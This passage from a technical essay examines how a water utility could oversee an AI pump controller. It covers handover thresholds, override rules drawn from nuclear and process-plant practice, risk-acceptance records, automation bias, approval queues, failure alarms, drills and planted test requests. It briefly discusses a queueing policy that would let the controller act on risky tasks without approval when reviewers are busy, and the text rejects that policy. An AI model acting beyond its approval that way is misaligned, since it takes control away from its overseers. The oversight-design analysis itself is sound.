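- A requested handover always happens, but costs *h* + *a*. The unrequested takeover is the cheaper of the two only if *D* ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*).

Both conditions can hold only if

*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

Banik and Hovakimyan use *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. If the person would act less than 60 percent of the time, the system shouldn't depend on the person taking over unasked. The designer can instead have the AI ask for help, alert the person, or make taking over easier. Reducing *h* to 0.1, for instance, would lower the threshold to 0.33.

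They also suggest that someone who is consistently above the threshold may be intervening too much and might need to trust the AI more. This would be risky advice for a water utility, because frequent takeovers may mean that the controller is bad. The supervisor should rule that out before encouraging that person to trust it more.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated three-second drone descent, with the person also simulated. Their switching policy had a cost of 40.5 (lower is better), compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant AI control. That is 6 and 11 percent lower, although the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 percent. A simple rule that handed control to the person whenever the error was large had the highest cost, 55.3.

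They blame unnecessary switches for that last result, but the simple rule switched only 0.92 times per run on average, about half as often as their own policy. A more likely explanation is that they penalized switching more heavily the further the drone was from its target, so a rule that waited for a large error incurred the largest penalty per switch. Late takeovers may also be worse for a water tank, since an operator who takes over early has more water and more time, but they assumed the penalty in their simulation rather than measuring it.

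Neither paper shows how people behave in a real control room. Yan and colleagues' real data come from AI coding agents. They assume that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately, and they exclude emergency stops. The software sets only the probability of a switch at each moment, and even at the highest setting the average wait is about 3 percent of the run, or 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Banik and Hovakimyan assume that the person's chance of acting is 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 in successive phases. In both models, control passes straight to a person, whereas an operator at the water utility would usually switch to an older automatic rule.

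A utility could try to estimate *p* from its own records, as Banik and Hovakimyan propose, by dividing the number of takeovers by the number of times the AI was in control and had not asked for help. But on most nights there is no reason to take over, so the figure would be close to zero even for an excellent operator. Unannounced drills would be more informative. The utility could feed a false level reading to a training simulator during a busy shift, then record how many operators took control and how long the handover took.

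## Writing the rule for operating past the buffer

An operator can usually take control from the AI without permission, because the fallback keeps the tank's reserve. Using that reserve to save money needs approval. Suppose the controller sends a request one evening to lower the buffered limit by 500 m³ until eleven, when electricity becomes cheap. Before anyone can answer, the utility needs a rule for who may approve the request, what they must write down, and how the limit returns to normal.

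### Which limits anyone may override

A utility can divide its limits according to what happens when the system crosses them:

| | Nobody may override to save money | Needs risk acceptance | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crossing the limit does | Harms people or equipment by itself | Causes harm only if something else goes wrong too | Costs the utility money at worst |
| Tank example | The hard limit of 2,000 m³ | The buffered limit of 3,854 m³ | The preferred level at the start of the evening |
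| Other example | The highest pressure the mains can bear | The longest time the pumps may stay off | The preferred number of pump starts in a night |

Most of the arguments will be about the limits in the second column. Crossing one usually has no visible effect, so staff may come to treat these limits as preferences, like those in the third column.

The first column includes the words "to save money" because a limit that nobody may cross for any reason can be dangerous. For example, the operator might have to drain the tank below the hard limit if contaminated water entered it. American nuclear regulators had to deal with this problem after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania.

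### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's licence conditions and technical specifications set its operating limits and many of its procedures. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) proposed to change its rules, staff were not allowed to depart from these requirements under any circumstances. At Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate tanks called accumulators to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks. The Commission also feared that emergency procedures might conflict, or that a routine test might fall due during an accident and distract the crew.

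The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is short. In the text published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if two conditions hold:

- The plant needs the action immediately to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

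Under 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it.

This rule serves safety, not performance. A cheaper schedule could never justify a departure, and even a good safety reason is not enough if there is time to amend the licence. The tank request would fail every part of the test. There is no emergency, the utility knows its tariff in advance, and the operator can protect the town by simply running the pumps. (A separate paragraph, 50.54(dd), allows departures in a national security emergency, which doesn't help the water utility either.)

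The closest nuclear equivalent to an economic override is a notice of enforcement discretion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases in which the regulator may choose not to enforce a requirement because compliance would force an unnecessary shutdown or power reduction with no corresponding benefit to health and safety. According to the commission's *Revisions to Staff Guidance for Implementing NRC Policy*, the discretion lasts for a specified period, and the plant may still face enforcement over whatever caused the problem. The tank request wouldn't qualify either, since the buffer does protect the town.

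The Commission considered requiring its own staff to agree to each emergency departure, but decided against it. That requirement would have shifted the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and the inspector on site might not have been qualified to judge the action. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision because, as he understood it, ordinary reactor operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications.

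*Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later complicated this reasoning by treating the senior operator as only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, they decide, even if they hold no operator's licence and don't consult anyone who does. A plant may require both the senior operator and the more senior staff to agree. A water utility would be wise to do so for planned overrides, because its manager may know far more about the budget than about how the pumps work.

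The regulations for newer reactor designs also treat refusing and permitting differently. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows a reactor to vary its output to follow demand if an operator, an automated control system or automatic protection can immediately refuse unsafe demands. But only a person can approve an emergency departure from the licence. The same division would suit the tank, where software could refuse a request to use the reserve but never grant one.

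The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews each departure afterwards. Its reporting guidelines require a notification and a written report. In 1982 it planned to take enforcement action only if the departure had been unreasonable in the circumstances.

Several companies doubted that this would reassure operators. Arkansas Power & Light, in comments filed alongside those of the Utility Workers Union of America (1982), warned that staff would be reluctant to use the rule if doing so invited enforcement. It wanted a guarantee covering actions that were taken in good faith and were reasonable given the information available at the time. Consumers Power feared that a subjective review would make operators wait until much later in an accident before departing from normal requirements. Florida Power & Light, by contrast, saw no need for detailed enforcement standards. The union asked whether "public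 health and safety" included its members inside the plant, and the Commission's reporting guidelines now include them.

A water utility could adopt a similar emergency clause for all its limits. If only one operator is on duty at night, the clause would have to allow that person to act alone, with a review the next day.

### Bypasses in process plants

Bypasses at chemical plants and refineries are a model for planned departures. Many of these plants have safety instrumented systems, which are separate automatic protections, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A bypass keeps such a protection from acting while the plant continues to run, usually so that technicians can repair or test part of the system. The international standard IEC 61511 governs bypasses. Like the nuclear rule, it was developed around human operators and conventional software.

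According to Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override*, which quotes the main clauses, the plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Compensating measures are temporary, planned ways of managing the risk while the protection is impaired. Staff need written procedures for starting and ending the bypass, and must know how long it may last. Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication and a log entry, and must leave the alarms and manual shutdown working.

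The time limit on a bypass comes from the maximum repair time that engineers assume when they calculate whether the plant's risk is tolerable, according to Ed Marszal, who runs the process-safety consultancy Kenexis. A longer bypass invalidates their calculation. Marszal says 72 hours is a common limit because it lets a device that fails at half past five on a Friday wait for Monday's day shift. That figure has little scientific basis, but it still works if the engineers use the same 72 hours in their calculation.

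If no other device does the bypassed device's job, a person usually has to do it. Marszal would have the plant write down which measurement that person watches, at what value they act and what they do, and then check that they have enough time to do it. But *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, credits an operator's response to a basic safety alarm with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. If the bypassed device had reduced risk by a factor of 100, the risk during the bypass would be at least ten times as high.

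Technicians can also "force" a value, which makes the software use a fixed number regardless of the sensor reading. The tank example shows why IEC 61511 restricts this practice. An operator who forced the level reading to 5,000 m³ would defeat the safety filter, the level alarms and the controller's planning at the same time. A limit override should therefore change the limit in the filter and leave the reading alone.

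| | 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | IEC 61511 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting people in an emergency | Mostly repairing or testing a protective device |
| Analysis beforehand | A quick judgement that no permitted action is good enough | A hazard analysis |
| Approval | At least a licensed senior operator | Authorisation under the plant's own procedure |
| Duration | None stated | A maximum set in advance |
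| Afterwards | Notification and a written report to the regulator | Removal of the bypass and an updated log |

The tank request has more in common with the bypass, because the utility can plan it and calculate its risk. But a bypass for repair helps keep a protection working, while the tank override only saves money. Instrumentation Tools distinguishes process overrides, which a plant uses for operating reasons, from those used for maintenance, and advises analysing their risk more carefully. The utility should therefore expect to meet a stricter standard than a technician testing a sensor.

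### What the acceptance must record

For the tank request, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Buffered limit lowered from 3,854 m³ to 3,354 m³ |
| Reason | Price spike until 23:00, with an expected saving of €1,000 |
| Probability and harm | 1.2% chance of breaching the hard limit instead of 0.1%; estimated loss of €50,000 |
| Compensating measures | Crew standing by at the spare pump; both level gauges checked; fire service informed |
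| Approver | The duty manager for water supply, by name, with the operator's agreement |
| Expiry | 23:00, or at once if there is a fire, a burst main, a pump failure or a disagreement between the gauges |
| Automatic return | Pumps start at 23:00; level back to 3,854 m³ by 01:00 |

As with the size of the buffer, the probability should come from a program other than the AI controller. The stated harm should include losses to residents and businesses as well as the utility's own costs.

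A compensating measure belongs in the record only if it reduces the risk. "Operator to monitor closely" probably adds nothing, because the operator was already watching the tank. A crew at the spare pump could reduce the risk substantially. If they halved the time needed to restore pumping, and forecast errors in different hours were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 600 to 424 m³. The chance of a breach would then be about 0.07 percent, even with the smaller buffer. At €50,000 a breach, the crew would be worth paying up to about €565.

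The automatic return takes some planning because the tank needs time to refill after the software instantly restores the limit, and the approver needs to know how long that will take. At 23:00 the level might be 500 m³ below the restored limit. If the pumps supplied 250 m³ an hour more than the town was using, the town would be without its full reserve until 01:00, two hours after the saving ended.

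The safety filter might not speed up the refill either. With the barrier condition described earlier and *γ* = 0.2, it would require the tank to recover only a fifth of the remaining shortfall each hour, so the tank could still be 164 m³ short at four in the morning. The record should therefore give both the limit and a deadline for restoring the water.

The buffered limit should return automatically when the override expires because, unlike returning control to the AI after a takeover, restoring the limit makes operation more cautious. If the approver wants another hour, that should require a new request with a new estimate, since the tank will be lower and the evening's demand clearer. The control screen should show the override for as long as it lasts, so that an operator who arrives at ten doesn't mistake 3,354 m³ for the usual limit.

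### Deciding on the tank request

With its full buffer of 1,854 m³, the tank has a 0.1 percent chance of breaching the hard limit. Releasing 500 m³ leaves 1,354 m³, or 2.26 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 1.2 percent. If a breach costs €50,000, then:

added expected loss = (1.2% − 0.1%) × €50,000 = €550

| | Gain from waiting for cheap electricity | Added expected loss | Net result |
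|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | €25 | €550 | −€525 |
| Price spike | €1,000 | €550 | +€450 |

The manager should refuse the request on a normal day, when it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the estimated loss were ten times too high. During the price spike the request looks worthwhile, but that conclusion is much less certain. The manager should refuse then too if a breach would cost more than about €91,000, and a warehouse fire without enough water could easily cost more than that. The €50,000 estimate for the cost of a breach therefore needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of its probability.

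The probability depends on the kind of evening. The next table applies the error patterns from the earlier sizing examples to the same request:

| Forecast errors | Chance of a breach with the full buffer | After releasing 500 m³ | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 600 m³ | 0.1% | 1.2% | €550 |
| Calm night, standard deviation of 450 m³ | 0.002% | 0.13% | €65 |
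| Stormy night, standard deviation of 1,000 m³ | 3.2% | 8.8% | €2,800 |
| Actual use averages 300 m³ above forecast | 0.5% | 3.9% | €1,730 |
| Fat tails | 0.6% | 1.5% | €425 |

The normal-day request fails in every row. The price-spike request fails on a stormy night, or if the controller tends to send requests on evenings when its forecast is too low. Both could easily happen during a price spike. A cold snap can raise electricity prices and burst pipes on the same evening, so the request may be most tempting when the reserve is most valuable.

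The fat-tails row is misleadingly reassuring. The added loss is smaller because the risk was already higher before the override. But in a breach, storage would fall about 750 m³ below the hard limit on average, compared with about 210 m³ for normal errors, and a deeper breach would probably cost more than €50,000.

The manager also doesn't have to choose between 500 m³ and nothing. Suppose the saving during the spike is proportional to the water released:

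| Water released | Gain | Added expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m³ | €500 | €138 | +€362 |
| 500 m³ | €1,000 | €551 | +€449 |

Releasing half the water gives about 80 percent of the net benefit for a quarter of the added risk. Given how uncertain the probability and the loss are, the smaller release is the better choice. A request form with only "approve" and "reject" would leave out the smaller release, so the controller should present at least one smaller option.

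The utility should also count its approvals. If it released the full 500 m³ on 30 evenings in a winter, and the tank fell to its lowered limit each time, the chance of at least one breach would be about 30 percent, compared with 3 percent with the full buffer. Each approval might look sensible by itself, but a cap on overrides per season would make somebody consider the total. If the utility keeps reaching the cap, it should review the size of the buffer, much as some reservoir operators seek approval for a longer deviation from their storage rules.

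### Whether a signature reduces the risk

Critics may object that a risk acceptance only ensures that there is someone to blame, since signing the form doesn't change how much water the tank holds. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin describes how a person supervising an AI system can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the legal and moral consequences of its failures. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom its automated system had failed to classify correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that regulators who require a task that people can't reliably perform are in effect requiring a breach of duty.

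The objection is convincing if the shift operator has to sign. An operator alone at night cannot pay for a standby crew or decide that the utility can afford a €1,000 electricity bill. They may also be unable to check the 1.2 percent. If the tank ran dry, the record would contain the operator's name and very little about the manager who had asked for lower bills. If operators approve requests out of habit, the signature doesn't protect the town.

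The best rule requires approval from someone who controls the necessary resources and bears the consequences. The duty manager can pay for the crew, release only half the water, or refuse and accept the consequences. Requiring the manager's signature can then reduce the risk, because the person who has to choose can change the outcome.

Htin's proposals partly support this. They would make the company that deploys an AI system responsible for giving its staff a workable role, rather than just placing a person in the loop. Htin also cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but applies it mainly to AI developers, who can make their systems easier to understand. For the tank, the cheapest precaution is usually to leave the water in it, and the utility makes that decision.

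Even if a manager has to sign the override, the operator should be able to veto it, because the manager may not know that one of the pumps has been making a strange noise. American fatigue rules for nuclear workers divide a decision in a similar way. According to FindLaw, a shift manager or senior site manager must determine that a waiver of the work-hour limits is necessary, and a supervisor must separately assess the worker face to face.

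Much of the loss also falls on residents rather than the utility. If the utility had to pay only €2,000 of the €50,000, its added expected loss would be €22, so it would expect to profit from approving the request even on an ordinary evening, when the gain is only €25. The manager must therefore count the full €50,000 loss, and someone outside the utility, such as the fire service, should help set the limits.

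A record made beforehand can also expose the company to liability. Htin uses a traditional negligence test: a party is at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Keeping the 500 m³ on a normal day costs €25 and avoids an expected loss of €550, so a manager who released it would be documenting the utility's negligence. During the price spike, the same test would favour the manager, provided that the estimates were reasonable. Htin warns that courts often judge AI failures with hindsight because it is unclear what precautions a reasonable operator or developer should have taken. A dated estimate would at least show what the manager knew at the time.

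The utility will also need to avoid hindsight bias in its own reviews. At a 1.2 percent risk, about one approval in 83 will end in a breach even if every decision was sound. If the utility punishes the manager for that breach, the next manager may refuse worthwhile requests or, worse, record risks as lower than they believe them to be.

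## Making sure the operator can judge the request

A manager's signature protects the town only if the manager can tell a good request from a bad one. That depends largely on things the utility controls, such as what the screen shows, how many alarms are sounding and how many other requests are waiting.

### How approval fails

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The machine usually does the routine work and the operator handles abnormal conditions, so the operator faces the most difficult cases with little practice. A rule that lets the AI controller run the pumps and sends only the risky decisions to a person has the same weakness.

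One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. After 200 sound requests, an operator may approve the next one without noticing that its forecast leaves out a burst main. People also lose track of a process that runs itself. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that passive supervisors quickly become less vigilant and more tired, and that they lose skills they don't use. An operator who has lost track must first work out why a pump is off before judging a request, and may not have time if forty alarms are sounding.

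Loss of skill can affect an operator's decision even when nothing has failed. An operator who no longer feels able to run the pumps by hand has a reason to approve whatever the AI proposes, because refusing might mean taking over.

The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs, the bias was usually much weaker or absent. This is somewhat reassuring for control rooms, where operators know the plant and care about it. But an expert who has seen hundreds of justified requests may have little incentive to check the next one.

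The remedies can backfire too. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. For example, a utility that adds a page to the checklist after every careless approval may end up with a checklist that nobody reads.

### An experiment in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 people in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results from 87 of them. Most were chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25. The first group worked with unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI advice as well. The AI detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps needed to recover.

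Each participant dealt with three faults. Two involved falling pressure in a storage tank and set off few alarms. The third was a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes.

| Support added | Effect in the two simpler faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms in one fault, otherwise little change | Fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm |
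| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one fault, more consistent performance in the other | No clear improvement |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, with fewer alarms | No clear improvement |

The AI therefore helped least when an operator would most need help. With only 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result for prioritised alarms is also uncertain. The difference in errors was only just significant, and Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, so they could expect one or two to look significant by chance.

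Even in the simpler faults, the AI made people faster but did not measurably reduce the share who failed, although the consequences were less severe in one of those faults. More importantly for approval rules, no group received deliberately bad advice. A participant who did whatever the AI suggested would have done very well, but would be a poor judge of a request to drain the tank.

Reducing the number of alarms is still a sensible first step, since it helps even when the AI is off. If a pumping station loses power, the operator needs one alarm about the power supply rather than a separate alarm for every pump and valve. The software should also hold back requests meant to save money while many alarms are active.

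### What the approval screen should show

Suppose that the tank holds 4,354 m³ at seven in the evening and loses 250 m³ an hour with the pumps off. It would reach its buffered limit at nine and be 500 m³ below it at eleven. For the price-spike request, the screen might show:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit at stake | Buffered limit lowered from 3,854 m³ to 3,354 m³; hard limit of 2,000 m³ unchanged |
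| Forecast and uncertainty | 3,354 m³ at 23:00; 1.2% chance of breaching the hard limit without a standby crew, or 8.8% on a stormy night |
| Best alternative | Release 250 m³ and start the pumps at 22:00, for half the saving and a quarter of the added risk |
| Time left | Decide by 20:00 |
| Result of doing nothing | Pumps start by 21:00; the town keeps its full reserve and the utility forgoes the €1,000 saving |

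Mussi and colleagues describe a Last Time To Decide for each decision on a power grid, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a standby crew must be at the spare pump by nine and needs an hour to get there, the manager must approve by eight. Refusing takes only as long as starting the pumps. The request should therefore lapse at eight, and the screen should show that time, because a manager who sees only the nine o'clock deadline may approve the plan too late for the crew to arrive in time.

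The result of doing nothing may be the most useful entry, because it lets a busy manager see that ignoring the request is safe. If the screen showed only the €1,000 saving and a countdown, the manager might feel pressured to accept.

Offering several plans can also make people compare them instead of just agreeing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission control room. It gives operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. But several plans from the same software may all rely on the same bad forecast, so the tank screen should include at least one plan that the AI did not produce, such as the schedule the old level-based rule would follow.

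A second calculation can reveal a doubtful recommendation before anyone sees it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a system in which one model calculates an exact setting for the operator to enter and a separate model calculates a plausible range. If the setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. A water utility could similarly compare the controller's demand forecast with one from a simpler program and, if they differ widely, show the manager both to make clear that the forecast is in doubt.

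Where the advice appears on screen also matters. Germany's rail infrastructure company is testing software that recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains, and dispatchers currently see its suggestions on a separate display from the central control system. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, expect that integrating the two will make communication much simpler. Integration could also make it easier to accept a suggestion than to think about it. Dispatchers under time pressure may need that convenience, but a manager with an hour to consider a tank request has time for an extra step.

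### Explanations, delays and second approvers

Designers have proposed several ways to make people think before they accept advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions explanations and "cognitive forcing functions", which prompt people to reflect on a recommendation. For example, the manager might have to enter a decision before seeing the AI's.

A utility shouldn't assume that an explanation will help the manager judge a request. Mussi and colleagues favour transparent AI, but acknowledge that evidence of its effect on response times, workload and awareness is limited. An explanation can also make a bad request more persuasive. For example, "Demand is low because the evening is mild" sounds reasonable and may distract the manager from a pump that is out of service.

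A forced two-minute delay does little harm if the request arrives hours ahead, but the manager may spend it answering email. A better check would be to ask the manager for something that requires reading the screen, such as the expected level at eleven or the most likely reason the forecast could be wrong.

Second approvers help most if they judge independently. Suppose that each of two people misses 20 percent of bad requests. If they decide separately, both miss only 4 percent. But if the second person sees the first signature and simply copies it half the time, 12 percent get through:

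20% × (50% + 50% × 20%) = 12%

The software should therefore hide the first person's answer until the second person has decided. The need for independent judgments is also a reason to pair the duty manager with the operator rather than with another manager who relies on the same report.

A utility could test these measures in a simulator by giving staff a mix of good and bad requests and randomly adding the delay, explanation or second approver. To reliably detect a drop from 30 to 15 percent in the share of bad requests that staff miss, it would need about 120 bad requests with the measure and 120 without it. Few utilities have enough staff to do this quickly, so several would have to pool their results.

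### When requests arrive faster than people can answer

Even a well-designed screen is of little use if the operator has no time to read it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model people who review an AI's work as a queue. The smallest number of tasks that people must handle is:

requests per hour = tasks per hour × share too risky to automate

Under any safety rule, if more requests arrive than people can review, either the queue grows indefinitely or the AI must carry out tasks that the rule reserves for people.

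The share too risky to automate rises when the AI becomes less reliable. After a change in water use, for example, a forecast that used to carry a 1 percent risk might carry 2 percent, which pushes more of the controller's actions over the threshold for approval. Suppose that a regional control room's AI proposes 60 actions an hour, and one operator needs six minutes on average to review a request and can therefore handle ten an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula for a queue gives these results:

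| Share needing approval | Requests per hour | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 20% | 12 | Keeps growing, with two more requests waiting every hour |

Raising the share from 10 to 15 percent increases the number of requests by half but quadruples the average wait. The control room would therefore get very little warning before it became overloaded.

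Wang and Rachev's stability test uses the average over good and bad periods. If the AI is unreliable in one shift out of five, the average is:

80% × 6 + 20% × 12 = 7.2 requests an hour

This is below ten, so the queue always clears eventually. But over an eight-hour bad shift it would grow by 16 requests, and by the end a new request would wait more than an hour and a half. The backlog would take another four hours to clear after the AI recovered. A control room that passes the stability test may still be far too slow for a request that needs an answer within thirty minutes, so it should plan for its worst shift.

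Wang and Rachev also prove that the optimal policy sends fewer tasks to people as the queue grows, leaving the AI to handle riskier ones alone. The policy sends people more tasks when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that errors do enough harm compared with congestion. They simulated a team that moderates online content, where leaving a backlog of posts can be worse than making a few mistakes.

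A water utility should not copy the part about queues, because it would let the controller drain the tank without permission when the operator was busy. The utility can let unanswered requests lapse instead, so the water stays in the tank. If the AI has become so unreliable that requests are piling up, the operator should return the plant to its fallback state.

The simulation is weak evidence. The adaptive policy had an average cost of 26, which was 55 percent less than with a fixed threshold. But with the paper's parameters, a fixed threshold that sent the riskiest 40 percent of tasks to people would have an average cost of about 24, less than the supposedly optimal policy. Wang and Rachev probably compared their policy with a badly chosen threshold. They also give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five people handling 1.2 each can manage only six. The rule about capacity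 is more useful because it doesn't depend on the simulation.

The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and don't speed up under pressure. In a real control room, an operator facing 12 requests an hour might spend four minutes on each instead of six. The queue would disappear, and a supervisor who watched only the queue would think everything was fine. The utility should therefore also track review times and limit how many requests the controller may send in a shift.

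### Alerts when the AI expects to fail

An AI that could detect when it might fail could spare the operator from watching it constantly. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, held a competition to encourage this. About 100 participants entered software that ran a simulated power grid through 24 scenarios, each lasting up to a week. The software could raise an alarm when its confidence in its plan was low.

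To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited amount of attention. Each alarm used one unit, the operator could save up at most three, and attention recovered at 1.5 units a day. An alarm counted as useful if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a failure, ideally 35 minutes before. This would give a person time to study the problem.

The two best entries each failed in eight scenarios. One gave useful warning of five failures and the other of four. The better one raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the time it kept the grid running, so an operator would have answered roughly 16 alarms for each useful warning. Some of the other alarms may have been about real difficulties that the software then solved, but many operators would probably have started ignoring the alarms.

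Marot and colleagues also found that failures become harder to predict as the controller becomes more capable. They tested an alarm that sounded when lines were overloaded, or when a simulation showed that losing another line would overload them. It gave useful warning of 21 of 24 failures when the controller did nothing, but only 13 of 24 when the controller tried to fix problems. An overload nearly always leads to failure if nobody acts, but a capable controller fixes the easy problems, so the remaining failures have more complicated causes.

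Later software predicts failures more directly. The software in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna and Hassouna, 2024) correctly classified whether a simulated grid would survive in 87 percent of cases. Failures on a real grid are rare, so most alarms could still be false. If one hour in 100 came before a failure, and the software were right 87 percent of the time whether or not a failure was coming, only about one alarm in 16 would be genuine. A control room should ask what share of alarms are genuine before buying such a tool, because accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often false alarms will interrupt the operator.

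None of these tests involved human operators. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, aims to study people as well. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for assessing operators' workload and trust, but it gives no results from human operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists failure prediction among the alarm functions of the project's open-source software. The project runs until March 2027, and its publications so far support the design of these alerts more than they support any claim that the alerts improve human decisions.

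The water utility can start with simpler alerts based on the triggers in its takeover rule. The controller could also alert the operator when conditions differ from any in its training data. Each alert should state the problem and how long the operator has to respond, and the utility should count how many alerts turn out to matter.

### Drills without the AI

A utility can find out whether its staff could run the pumps without AI only by having them do it. The drill should last through the morning peak, because an operator may keep the tank steady all evening and still leave too little water for six o'clock. A reasonable sequence is:

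1. Begin in a simulator, and switch off the AI's forecasts and alarm sorting as well as the controller. Staff may depend on these more than they realise.
2. Repeat the drill at the real plant when demand is low and the tank is full. A second operator should be present, and everyone should agree on a level at which the drill ends.
3. Once this works, run drills in the simulator without warning, at night and with the least experienced staff.
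4. Add a fault, such as a level gauge that sticks.

The drill's main result is how long the staff take to gain stable control. If the town uses 350 m³ an hour and every pump is off, the 1,854 m³ buffer lasts a little over five hours. A crew that needs six hours fails the drill, even if it makes no mistakes. The utility should then enlarge the buffer or improve the training. Either way, it should use the measured time when it next calculates the buffer.

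A few successful drills don't show that operators will rarely fail. If all 20 operators pass once, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The utility should therefore repeat the drills. To also measure how fast skills fade, it could test half its operators every three months and the rest every six, then compare their results.

Air traffic control offers a model for setting the standard. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use human instructors to assess AI in a simulator course that regulators have certified for trainee controllers. A water utility could give its AI and its staff the same exercises. It would then know which situations the AI handles badly and whether the staff who are supposed to take over handle them better.

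Staff also keep their skills if they have real decisions to make between drills. Mussi and colleagues suggest making the operator a "director" who instructs the AI rather than just watching it. At the water utility, the operator might choose each evening among several plans that all keep the full reserve, and run the pumps by hand one night a month.

### Detecting approvals given by habit

A manager may approve most requests because the controller sends good ones, or because the manager has stopped reading them. The utility can tell which by occasionally planting a bad request. If two managers each approve 45 of 50 real requests, but one rejects nine of ten planted requests and the other rejects only one, the second manager is approving requests out of habit.

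A planted request should contain a mistake that a careful reader could find on the screen, such as a plan that relies on a pump under repair. If somebody approves the request, the software must keep it from reaching the pumps and should immediately tell that person it was planted. Staff should know that the utility plants requests, but not when. Knowing this may also keep them more alert, because they can expect some requests to be bad.

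A utility can use ordinary records to help decide which approvals to examine. Amazu and colleagues predicted whether participants would fail by using data from the simulator's logs, including reaction times, the alarms participants acknowledged and the displays they opened. They wanted a method that wouldn't require operators to wear eye trackers or other sensors. A utility could similarly look for approvals that took less than ten seconds, or that came before the manager had opened the forecast.

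These signs do not always indicate poor judgement. In the alarm flood studied by Amazu and colleagues, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more alarms and made fewer errors, although the researchers suggest that acknowledging many alarms may mean an operator has failed to recognise the important one. A fast approval may come from a manager who studied the same plan an hour earlier, so the utility should ask about it before concluding that the manager was careless.

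More practice may help a manager who misses planted requests that others catch. But if nearly all the managers miss the same request, the utility should redesign the screen or reduce the number of requests, because replacement managers would probably miss it too.

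## Calculating what the buffer and the approvals cost

A utility that looks only at its electricity bills will nearly always decide that the buffer is too large. To judge the buffer fairly, the utility has to weigh the savings from a smaller buffer against the cost of any additional breaches. It should also weigh the time approvals take on every request against the losses they occasionally prevent.

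### Choosing a baseline

The cost of a buffer is the difference between two ways of running the plant, so it depends on which two the utility compares. Suppose that moving a cubic metre of pumping from expensive to cheap hours saves €0.05, and that the AI controller moves 6,146 m³ a day while keeping the buffer for 0.1 percent risk:

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| A rule that always keeps the tank full | Saves €307 a day |
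| An old rule that already moved 3,000 m³ to cheap hours | Saves €157 a day |
| The same controller without a buffer | Gives up €93 a day |

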